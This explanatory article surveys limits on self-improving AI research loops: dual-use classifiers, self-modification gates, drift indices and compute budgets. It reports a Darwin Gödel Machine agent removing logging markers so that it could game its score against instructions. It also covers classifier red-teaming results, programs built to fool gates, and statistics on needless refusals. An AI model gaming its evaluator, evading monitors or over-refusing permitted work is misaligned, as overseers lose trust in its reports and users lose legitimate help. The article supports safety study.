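# Limits on self-improving AI research loops: dual-use classifiers, self-modification gates and compute budgets

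## How a self-improving research loop works and how it could escalate

A research loop is an automated system that repeatedly proposes an experiment, runs it, scores the result and uses the score to choose what to do next. Machine learning suits such loops well because its experiments are code, and a computer can often score the results within minutes. When a loop works on AI, its results can make later rounds faster or better, a process usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Researchers, companies and their critics disagree about how far this process can go and whether it needs limits of its own, such as a screen on what a loop may study, a test for each change it makes to itself, or a cap on the computing power it may use.

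The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s defined recursive self-improvement (RSI) as improvement in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in how well it does its tasks.

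Self-improving AI was theoretical for decades, but language models now revise their own answers, train on data they have generated and rewrite parts of their scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around a model that turn it into an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study improvement against a criterion that people have set, with a person auditing the outcome. Systems that validate and apply their own changes, and also rewrite the test that defines "better", are rare in the published work. Outsiders can see what happens inside the leading companies only as far as those companies publish it.

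### One cycle, step by step

*Autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a small loop that anyone with a single graphics processor can run. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, built it around three files. The human writes plain-language instructions in the first. The agent, an ordinary commercial coding assistant such as Claude or Codex, edits only the second, which contains the training code for a small language model. The third prepares the data and contains the evaluation, and the agent must not change it.

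A cycle begins when the agent reads the instructions and the training code and picks a change, perhaps a different learning rate or a deeper network. It edits the file and trains the small model for exactly five minutes. The evaluation code then computes validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. A lower number means better prediction, and because the measure does not depend on the model's vocabulary size, it allows a fair comparison between different designs. The agent keeps the change and builds on it if the number has fallen; otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else. Five-minute runs allow about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight.

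VentureBeat reported that the agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or just under 3%. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, described a longer run in which the agent worked for two days, tried 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy applied the 20 changes together to a larger but still fairly small model and cut its training time by 11%. VentureBeat gives the same result as a drop from 2.02 to 1.80 hours in the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. All these figures come from Karpathy himself.

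Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that companies such as Google and Microsoft have used for years to search for good model designs automatically. AutoML typically tries random or evolutionary variations within a space that a person has defined. Karpathy answered that his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can look things up on the internet. This difference matters for setting limits because nobody can list in advance everything such an agent might try, as an engineer could for an older AutoML search.

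In this design, the score alone decides which changes survive. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, first built a loop of this kind for robot navigation and found that it drifted into small refinements of whatever configuration was already winning. They also note that single-score loops are known to inflate their scores, for instance by changing random seeds or narrowing the validation data. To address these problems, they made the system record its prediction for each experiment, and the result that would refute it, before training starts. The system cannot alter this record afterwards. They ran the new system twice across eleven lines of research, once guided by a model of the researcher's preferences and once without it. In both runs it refuted about three quarters of its own hypotheses, so the record-keeping and division of labour seem to have been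 enough to stop the drift.

### What the loop improves

The autoresearch agent reads the source code of a different and much smaller model, not "its own source code", as VentureBeat wrongly reports. As Kahn points out, the agent does not touch its own training. The distinction matters because a loop can improve an outside artefact like this smaller model, its own scaffold, or the model that drives it. Better scaffolds and driving models feed back into the rate of improvement because the next round runs on them. A better outside artefact does so only if somebody uses it in AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes much the same distinction, calling a system self-evolving if it keeps what it has learned, and recursive only if it also revises whatever does the improving.

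Training a robot to navigate better does not improve the agent that trained it. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that pairs a language model with an evolutionary search over programs, is a less clear-cut example. It has produced faster matrix-multiplication code, better scheduling for data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. These are separate from AlphaEvolve itself, but Google uses them to run its AI infrastructure, and Chen and colleagues call this the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development. Karpathy's 20 changes could also feed back into AI development if a company used them to train a model that later ran such a research loop.

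Loops that rewrite their own scaffold don't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) lists several such loops, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites agent code and checks it against held-out tasks. In another, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the scaffold of an inner research agent and keeps the changes that survive held-out benchmarks. Such a loop probably has a performance ceiling. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a fixed set of weights W has a best attainable performance, V*(W). Rewriting the scaffold can widen the range of things the system can do with those weights. Once no rewrite widens that range further, performance levels off at or below V*(W), and only a change to the weights or the architecture can raise the ceiling. Frozen weights alone don't show that a loop is about to level off, because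 that depends on whether its rewrites are still widening the range.

AI agents can already manage part of a model's training, but the self-improvement loop is not yet closed. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) put a team of agents in charge of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Some agents monitored the run for problems, others debated possible fixes, and one decided what to apply, all within a budget and a fixed evaluation set by people. In one run, which trained a coding model for 14.7 days, the agents repaired 11 failures and the model's first-attempt success on software tasks rose from 52.29% to 65.13%. In another, the agents proposed 131 changes and deployed 20, all of them refinements of the existing recipe. Three of the proposals tried to redesign the learning rule, and none of those was deployed. The agents in that run used a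 GPT model to train Qwen3-4B, a small model from another company, so the improved model did not direct the next round. The same machinery would also work for training a successor to the model that runs it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursion that runs through a whole research organisation, including its people, agents, automated tests and data centres, so no single program has to rewrite itself. It adds that a growing AI share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of this kind. Growth also depends on the strength of the feedback. If each gain leads to another half as large, the total levels off at twice the first gain. If each gain leads to one at least as large, nothing in the arithmetic stops the growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models an entire AI research operation in roughly these terms, accounting for the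 part of each gain that is lost along the way, the delay before the rest speeds up research, and the rising difficulty of further progress.

### How a loop could escalate

One danger is that a loop moves into harmful subject matter, because the autoresearch cycle works the same way whatever it studies. Karpathy wrote that an agent swarm could work on "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". If the metric were how often a program breaks into a server instead of bits per byte, the same cycle would search for better attacks. The limit meant to prevent this is a dual-use classifier, a model that flags requests, plans or outputs that could serve both legitimate and seriously harmful ends.

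A loop could also become better at improving itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. In the workshop's most worrying scenario, AI at first adds perhaps 20% to research productivity, then multiplies it by ten, a hundred and a thousand as it takes over more of the work, while human understanding of the process falls towards zero. People would have less oversight of the research and less time to react to its results. The limit aimed at this risk is a self-modification gate, a test that a change to the loop must pass before the loop keeps it. For a whole company, the counterpart is a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. It is often combined with a safety case, a structured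 argument that a system or training run is acceptably safe.

A loop can also use more resources by running longer, starting more agents or moving its experiments to bigger models. Karpathy expects the leading laboratories to do all of this, with swarms of agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas "to increasingly larger scales". A run budget sets a hard limit on the time, tokens, money or compute that one run and anything it starts may use. Similarly, a compute allocation rule sets what share of a company's computing power may or must go to a given purpose.

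Autoresearch already contains rough versions of two of these limits. The agent is not allowed to edit the evaluation file, although the README describes no lock on that file and its setup instructions include "disable all permissions". Each experiment is also limited to five minutes, which Karpathy chose to make experiments comparable, but this doesn't limit how many experiments the agent runs. There is no sign of a subject screen, which is reasonable for a toy language model.

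The kinds of escalation also affect one another. After Karpathy's 20 changes, an hour of computing produced about 12% more training than before, so a limit set in hours had become looser. A budget that looks strict when a run starts may not stay strict if the loop makes training more efficient.

The self-modification gate is sometimes called a "self-amplification guard", and the budget and allocation rules are sometimes called a "compute budget governor". Both terms are descriptive labels, not names of an established standard or product.

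### Two senses of dual use

Dual use usually refers to research that can both protect people and harm them. Work on how a virus spreads can help someone design a vaccine or build a weapon, and a tool that finds software flaws can help both defenders and intruders. In these cases the hazard lies in the subject of the research, so a classifier can look for that subject.

AI research is dual-use in another way. The steps that make a model more useful also make it more capable of harm, and no one can tell from the experiment itself which will follow. A better learning rate, for example, has no hazardous content, but it speeds up the training of a medical assistant and of a model that writes malware by the same amount. The ambiguity extends to safety work. In a statement that Mint reported in September 2026, OpenAI defends the pursuit of RSI partly by arguing that an "automated AI researcher can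 also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". A screen for pathogens or attack code would let almost all of this research through, so people who worry about AI research as such look to gates, budgets and thresholds.

People disagree about how much danger follows from skill at AI research. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe found it obvious that a system able to automate AI research would do well at most other things. Others thought it would need costly new data and slow trial and error in the physical world before it could do much in biology or manufacturing. If they are right, large effects outside AI companies would lag behind automation inside them, and governments could use that time.

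### Who holds which position

Public positions differ on whether to build the full loop at all and on how to limit it. The company positions below come from Mint's survey of the industry.

- Elon Musk wants to press ahead. He said in March 2026 that humans at his company xAI were "gradually getting less and less in the loop", and he expected full automation by the end of 2027 at the latest.
- OpenAI pursues RSI as a goal but concedes that it does not yet know how to get there safely, and says that the decision to proceed must depend on human control and on informed democratic choice.
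- Anthropic, which says its model Claude now leads 26% of its AI research and development, would slow or pause if its global competitors verifiably did the same.
- Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, favours systems that stay within limits by design and do not have high degrees of autonomy.
- Anthony Aguirre, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks that handing AI research over to AI is probably the worst idea in human history.
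- Engineers who build loops tend to put the bounds inside them. Tang and colleagues fix the budget and the evaluation, and leave decisions about new data sources and further spending to people.
- A more sceptical camp expects the loop to run into bottlenecks. Toner and colleagues borrow two diagrams from the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor to illustrate it: in one, the tasks that AI cannot do hold back all the rest, and in the other, progress keeps creating new work that only people can do. If either is right, a special limit has much less to prevent.

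These positions rest on forecasts that nobody can yet check properly. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that the field lacks even a clear framework for thinking about likely outcomes. It analyses the decision to start RSI as a game in which another party faces the same choice. Anthropic's offer to pause fits this model because it depends on what its rivals do and on whether anyone can verify it.

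## Screening what the loop is allowed to research

The most direct way to keep a research loop away from dangerous work is to control what it studies, since the cycle is the same for any subject. A cap on computing power would slow both a cancer project and a weapons project, while a good filter would stop only the weapons project. Filtering also doesn't require forecasting how fast AI will improve itself, which is what people disagree about most. Specialists can already name the most dangerous kinds of biological and chemical work, and AI companies run classifiers that screen live traffic for it.

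This argument holds only as far as a classifier can recognise dangerous work. The classifier can look for it at several points in the loop.

### Where a check can sit

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux et al., 2025) describes an automated system that carried out three psychology studies, using data it collected online from 288 people. A study took about 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, not counting roughly $4,500 in payments to participants. The system forms a hypothesis and writes a pre-registration report, which sets out its method before any data exist. It then runs the experiment, analyses the results, decides on follow-up experiments and drafts a paper.

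A classifier could check the work at each of these stages. The research goal is the easiest to check because it is short and there is only one per project, but it may reveal little about the work. The pre-registration report contains the whole method, and the system writes it before spending money or affecting anyone. The loop then acts on the world through tool calls and orders, for instance by running code against a server or buying a chemical. A check on the final paper can stop a dangerous result from spreading but cannot undo the experiment. The loop also has to repeat the goal check whenever it chooses a follow-up, since the follow-up has a new goal that no person has seen.

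Google screens research goals in Co-Scientist, a system that generates and ranks hypotheses for human scientists. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports a test with 1,200 adversarial goals on 40 topics and just over 2,000 safe ones. The system rejected every adversarial goal and accepted every safe one, a result the paper calls preliminary. By a standard statistical rule, these results are still compatible with missing up to about 0.25% of adversarial goals and wrongly rejecting up to about 0.15% of safe ones. People also chose which of Co-Scientist's ideas to test in the laboratory. In its leukaemia work, cancer specialists made that choice from the 30 top-ranked drug candidates. A fully automated loop has no such human review, so a harmful goal approved by mistake would lead to an experiment unless a later check caught it.

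*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes two layers of screening for self-driving laboratories, in which AI plans experiments and robots perform them. A content filter examines the plan, and then a "safety kernel", a small trusted program between the planner and the robots, allows only materials on an approved list. The kernel does not depend on the planning model's training, so it still works if someone has manipulated that model into proposing something harmful. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that the paper also discusses, instead checks requests against databases of controlled chemicals and weapons precursors and stops any match before planning begins. Such a list of forbidden materials misses any hazard that nobody has thought to add. An approved list blocks those hazards, but it also blocks harmless new chemistry. The first version of Safe-SDL leaves empirical deployment results for later versions, so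 the detection rate of its content filter is unknown.

Loops that work only on computers do not order materials, so the nearest equivalent for them would be a list of approved datasets, tools and network addresses.

### How Anthropic screens live traffic

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is acceptable. Language models use the rules to generate training examples for the classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, the constitution covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports results for the first version, which used one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. The two classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of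 running the model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut this cost by splitting the work into two stages. The first is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, a word or part of a word, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

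p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the activations, W and b are values learned in training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system also averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word does not cut off an answer.

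If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which judges the answer together with the question. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45. In December 2025, Anthropic tried this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score real conversations without affecting them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

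Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack four versions of the defence. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Classifier cost, relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
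| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new classifiers cost 3.5% as much as the older ones. If the older classifiers added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new ones add less than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the older systems in the two papers may differ.

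The other gains are less certain. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is too few to show that the newest system is harder to break than the two before it. The newest system also refuses slightly more live traffic than they do, although far less than the 0.38% that Anthropic uses as its main comparison. No tester found one method that worked on all eight questions in the newest system. Expert testers outside the paid programme did find such methods for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. A classifier of this kind can make misuse slow and difficult, but Anthropic's tests don't show that it makes it impossible.

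A probe also needs access to the model's activations. A laboratory that builds a loop on a rented commercial model can't see them, so it has to rely on the developer's probe or pay for a separate classifier.

### How OpenAI screens for biology

OpenAI set out a different two-stage design in July 2025 in the system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. A system card is a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. The first stage is a fast classifier that decides only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides where the content falls in a set of threat categories:

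- Biological weaponisation is help that has no likely legitimate use.
- High-risk dual-use biology is any help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying or deploying a self-replicating agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
- Low-risk dual-use biology consists of general explanations that would not enable anyone to do the laboratory work.

The system runs on all of the agent's traffic and scans user messages, tool calls and final answers, so it already covers most of the places where a loop could be caught. On a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic, the topic classifier found 96.0% of the biology content, and 73.7% of what it flagged was biology. On a deliberately difficult test, the reasoning model found 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. OpenAI built this test partly from examples that an earlier version of the monitor had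 missed, so the reasoning model's figures probably understate its performance on ordinary requests. The company accepted more false alarms in order to catch more dangerous content.

Anthropic's first-stage probe checks for signs that an exchange is harmful, while OpenAI's first-stage classifier checks for a topic. A topic filter saves money on a general chatbot because most conversations have nothing to do with biology and so skip the expensive second stage. It would save almost nothing on a loop devoted to biology research, since nearly every step would go to the second stage.

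### When dangerous proposals are rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. Suppose, for illustration, that research loops generate 1,000,000 proposals and 10 of them are dangerous. Ten thousand loops running at the speed of Karpathy's would produce that many proposals in a night. A classifier that detects 99% of dangerous proposals would catch about 10. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about a month of full-time work to check them.

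A second stage could detect 95% of the dangerous proposals it receives and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, about 9 dangerous proposals and 10 false alarms remain, which the reviewer can finish in just over three hours. Overall detection falls slightly, from 99% to about 94%.

This result depends heavily on how independent the two stages are. Harmless proposals that the first stage flags probably look dangerous, as vaccine work can, so the second stage is more likely to flag them too. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them instead of 1%, there would be 200 false alarms for the same 9 hits. Developers try to reduce this overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)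 reports that the company trains the model's own refusals on biology separately from its classifiers for the same reason. Neither source shows that the stages are fully independent.

The false-alarm rate in the example is realistic. Anthropic's 0.05% would mean 500 flags per million exchanges, almost all of them false if dangerous exchanges were as rare as in the example. The 99% detection rate is harder to defend. At the 83.8% that OpenAI measured on difficult cases, one or two of the ten dangerous proposals would get past that stage.

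### Projects that look harmless step by step

Checking each step separately can miss a danger that arises only when the steps are combined. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes harmful workflows made up of individually permissible steps. A research loop could produce a harmful combination without anyone intending it, because each experiment follows from the last result and nobody has to write down where the series is heading. *Safe-SDL* treats this as an unsolved problem and argues that safety frameworks will have to evaluate whole research programmes as well as individual experiments.

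A long project can give the screen more chances to detect misuse. OpenAI concluded from its study of biological threats that an attacker would have to keep using the model for weeks or months. If such a project needed 20 revealing steps, and each had an independent 30% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of completing all 20 unnoticed would be less than one in a thousand. But if each step looks entirely ordinary on its own, checking more of them one at a time does not help, and the classifier must evaluate each step together with the earlier ones.

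In *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI reports that it has made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations. For accounts it considers higher-risk, it gives the monitoring systems more context and makes the model refuse a wider range of requests.

A loop should be easier to follow than a chatbot user because its goal, proposals and results can all go into one log. The tamper-proof record of predictions that Zhang and colleagues built to stop their loop from drifting could serve this purpose too, and similar logs could help a company notice weapons research by its own internal agents. The main difficulty is the amount of rereading. A monitor that reread the full history before each of 700 experiments, the number in Karpathy's longer run, would have to process about 245,000 entries. A full review after every 50 experiments would reduce that to 5,250 entries,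 but the loop could then run 49 experiments before anyone checked its overall direction. A sensible compromise would be a brief check on every step and a full review at intervals, with an extra review whenever the loop changes its goal.

### Blocked research and trusted access

Much legitimate work in biology and computer security resembles the work that classifiers are meant to stop. OpenAI's high-risk biology category includes research on vaccines and medicines, and the company trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, practical help on dual-use topics. A scientist with a good reason to ask therefore gets the same general answer as anyone else.

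Stricter safeguards can also make a model refuse harmless questions. GPT-6 Astra needlessly refused 2.2% of prompts in OpenAI's test of benign biology questions, up from 1.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the rate of safe responses to dual-use prompts rose from 91.1% to 97.0%. The test prompts may not resemble a laboratory's real work, but at a rate of 2.2%, a loop that ran a hundred biology experiments overnight would stop about twice. With nobody there to rephrase the question or explain its purpose, the loop may sit idle until morning or abandon a useful line of research.

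Trusted-access programmes try to solve this by checking users and then relaxing the filter for them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model trained not to refuse sophisticated questions. OpenAI offers it only to approved organisations, which must show a legitimate research mission, a credible use and good control over who can access the model. It also verifies the businesses behind non-government applications. The model still refuses malicious requests that would help someone build a biological weapon. For computer security, OpenAI plans to extend Astra's advanced abilities to defenders in stages through its Daybreak programme. With Daybreak Blue access, Astra completed every task in a test of finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

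These programmes address the complaint about blocked science, but they fit people better than loops. Approval covers the purpose a person described in the application, while a loop chooses its own next experiment and can move away from that purpose without anyone deciding it should. OpenAI looks for use that does not match the approved purpose and can restrict or withdraw access. It runs automated monitors that block answers in real time on its widely available models, but not on GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Later review may be enough for a human researcher who works over several weeks, but a loop could finish a hundred experiments before the review begins. An organisation that gives a loop trusted access would therefore do well to run its own real-time check, set to the approved subjects.

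Screening by a few developers also does little if people can run the same project on another model. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compares how models respond to dangerous biology questions. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, refused less than half of the questions. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in capability. If so, a subject screen on closed models may delay a determined group by months, and longer protection would require controls elsewhere, such as on the sale of dangerous materials.

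### Whether AI research could be a screened subject

It is unclear whether any developer restricts its models' help with AI research. In the Astra card, OpenAI measures AI self-improvement as a capability, but the misuse safeguards it describes are for biology, chemistry and computer security. In one of the self-improvement tests, models try to find 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability.

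AI research would be hard to block selectively, because a filter that blocked the skills in these tests would also block safety audits and medical research. Six of the tasks in the debugging test involve finding misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments, which is safety work. Another test uses machine-learning competitions, including one on modelling living cells and one from OpenADMET, a drug-discovery project.

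Weapons classifiers work because experts can list which substances and procedures are dangerous and label examples of them. A faster training method contains nothing comparable to label. A classifier that recognised AI research as a topic would be easy to build, but it would flag every proposal in Karpathy's loop rather than a rare few, so the operator would have to allow or forbid the whole loop.

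Trusted access would not easily solve this problem either, because the organisations with the most capable research loops are the AI developers themselves, and each would be deciding whether to trust its own staff and systems. A limit on the amount of AI research would still require a definition of AI research, so that auditors could classify which uses of a model count, but mistakes in borderline cases could do less harm than under a ban.

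## Checking each change the loop makes to itself

A change to an AI agent's own code can affect everything the agent does afterwards, yet it may contain nothing for a subject filter to flag, and a spending cap may not stop it because it may cost nothing extra to run. Suppose an agent rewrites its scaffold and drops a slow step that checked whether a command might delete important files. Its score rises because it finishes more tasks in the same time, and every later version also lacks that check. A self-modification gate would test the new scaffold before the loop adopted it.

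Small gains in ability also compound. If each of 100 accepted changes makes the loop 1% more productive, it ends up about 2.7 times as productive, although no single change would have worried anyone. If the gate records every accepted change, developers can see the running total and set a level at which the loop must stop and wait for a person.

### How a gate works

A basic gate has five steps:

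1. Before the run, the developers freeze the evaluator. They put the test tasks, the scoring code and the acceptance rule where the loop cannot edit them.
2. The loop proposes a change and applies it to a copy of itself.
3. The gate runs the old and new versions on held-out tasks, which the loop has not seen. Some tasks measure ability. Others measure safety, for instance whether the agent stays within its permissions and reports failed experiments honestly.
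4. If the copy passes, it replaces the old version. If it fails, the gate deletes it and the loop carries on as before.
5. The gate logs the change, the scores and the decision, and keeps the old version so that developers can go back to it.

The gate should compare each new version with the original as well as with the one before it. If it let every version score up to 1% lower on safety than its predecessor, 50 changes could lower the safety score by almost 40% without the gate rejecting any of them.

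Held-out tasks also become less reliable with reuse. Each decision reveals a little about what the gate rewards, so after hundreds of rounds the loop may be overfitting to these tasks. Developers can slow this by replacing some of the tasks and hiding the detailed scores.

### Protecting the score

In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own agent code, became a well-known case of a loop gaming its score. Its developers wanted to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools it had not used, so their scoring code checked for these false claims using special markers in the agent's logs. One modified agent raised its score without fixing the problem. It removed the code that logged the markers, even though the developers had told it not to change them.

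Stricter separation between the loop and its evaluator can prevent much of this. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. The system runs the code it generates in isolated containers and turns off network access during experiments so that the code cannot download ready-made results. All measurements go through an evaluation harness that the experiment code can use but cannot rewrite. Before an experiment starts, the system also checks the code for defects such as hard-coded results.

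The system also keeps a registry of every number its experiments produce. After drafting a paper, it compares the numbers in the text with the registry and rejects the draft if any number in the abstract or results has no match. The agent that writes the paper can read the registry but cannot change it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent tampered with the logs that the scoring code relied on, so a read-only harness would not have been enough. The logging has to be protected from the agent too. AutoResearchClaw also changes itself by saving lessons from failed runs and adding them to the prompts of later ones, with a weight that halves every 30 days by default. The harness protects the measurements, but a bad lesson could still make later runs worse, so a full gate would also test new lessons.

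Even an evaluator that nobody can tamper with may reward the wrong thing. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this by construction in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. In their example, an agent can solve all ten tasks but takes too long on each for the answer to count, so its timed score is 0 out of 10. Each update makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. A gate that checks only the timed score accepts every update.

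Karpathy's loop has a time limit of this kind. His five-minute training runs could favour a change that speeds up early learning but harms it later, which is one reason his test of the 20 successful changes on a larger model was useful. Moser and colleagues similarly recommend using a short limit for everyday decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one.

They also prove that no fully automatic gate can judge every possible program correctly. A program could contain a copy of the gate, run it on itself, and then work well if the gate rejects it and badly if the gate accepts it. Adding randomness to the gate does not help. Hiding the gate's code makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists.

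The proof assumes that programs have no time limit. A gate with fixed time limits and a finite list of candidates can avoid the paradox, because a program that had to run the whole gate first would run out of time. But the guarantee then covers only the timed score, so the ten-task example is the more practical worry for a real research loop.

### Measuring drift from the original system

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a way to monitor how far a system has moved from its starting behaviour. Their Goal Drift Index (GDI) compares the system's current answers with its original ones in four ways:

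- Semantic drift (S) is the change in meaning, which they calculate from the angle between numerical representations of the two answers.
- Lexical drift (L) is the change in how often different words appear.
- Structural drift (T) is the change in features such as length, number of lines, lists and blocks of code.
- Distributional drift (D) is how far the recent answers as a group have moved from the original group.

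The framework learns the weights from a small set of examples in which people have marked whether substantial drift occurred. The result was:

GDI = 0.38S + 0.12L + 0.21T + 0.29D

For example, an answer with S = 0.2, L = 0.3, T = 0.5 and D = 0.4 has a GDI of about 0.33. That is below the stopping threshold of 0.44, so the process continues.

One of the framework's three other parts, which the paper calls a constraint-preserving loss, calculates the share of explicit rules that an answer satisfies, such as that the code must be valid or that the answer must not invent facts. The procedure lists the broken rules in the next prompt and asks the model to fix them. Despite the name, it doesn't add a term to a training objective. If an answer satisfies none of the rules, the process stops.

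Another part estimates the risk that quality will fall well below its previous best:

R = Φ((Q_best − δ − Q_next) / σ)

Here Q_best is the best quality so far, δ is the smallest drop that matters, Q_next is the quality that the recent trend predicts for the next cycle, and σ is how much quality has varied. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the best score is 0.80, the smallest important drop is 0.05, the predicted score is 0.78 and σ is 0.03, the risk is about 16%. The framework raises this estimate when quality has a clear downward trend, and warns if the estimate passes a set threshold. The formula is an approximation that assumes normally distributed errors, so it does not give a firm upper limit on the risk.

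The last part is the Capability Alignment Ratio, the gain in quality divided by the GDI. A high ratio means the system has improved a lot relative to how much it has drifted.

Sahoo and colleagues tested the framework on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. They used 63 tasks each from standard tests of programming, truthfulness and school mathematics, with up to 20 rounds of improvement per task.

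| Task type | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average GDI | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

Programming and mathematics improved by about 17–18% without breaking any rules. Truthfulness improved by less than 4%, and over half of its violations were fabricated claims. This makes sense because a program can check whether code is valid much more easily than whether a statement is true.

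The experiment had no comparison group without the safeguards, so it provides little evidence that they caused the good results. It also tested a mild form of self-improvement, in which each round gave the model feedback in a new prompt. The paper describes no changes to the model's weights or scaffold.

Some of the reported figures also conflict. The paper puts the share of tasks that converged at 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. It reports a Capability Alignment Ratio of 0.671 for programming, but its formula and averages give 0.123 / 0.320, or about 0.38. Averaging the ratio task by task could account for some of that gap, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

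The GDI also measures change rather than harm. Correcting a wrong answer counts as drift because it changes the answer's meaning. Altering a single word in a program can switch off a permission check but barely move the index. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed to evade the index might succeed, and that the index cannot reveal a problem present from the start. It could be a useful warning signal alongside direct safety tests, but it would be a poor replacement for them.

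### Errors that add up over a long run

Test scores vary by chance, so a gate will sometimes accept a change that does nothing or does harm. If a loop tests 700 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the gate will accept about 35 of them. Karpathy's longer run also tested 700 changes and found only 20 useful ones, so changes that pass by luck could easily outnumber useful ones.

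A statistical acceptance test limits the risk of false acceptances across many decisions by setting a total error allowance and dividing it among them. Keeping the chance of any false acceptance below 5% over 700 tests requires an error rate of at most about 0.007% per test. Under ordinary assumptions, each test then needs about three and a half times as many tasks to detect the same improvement as it would at a 5% error rate. The Statistical Gödel Machine, a 2025 proposal, applies this kind of error allowance to self-modification.

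A loop with no planned end has no fixed number of tests, so it can't divide its allowance equally and has to give later decisions smaller and smaller shares. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a gate can do this forever and still accept useful changes.

For each step n, δₙ is the chance that the gate accepts a change if the change is unsafe. TPRₙ, the true positive rate, is the chance that it accepts a change if the change is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

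Σδₙ < ∞ and ΣTPRₙ = ∞

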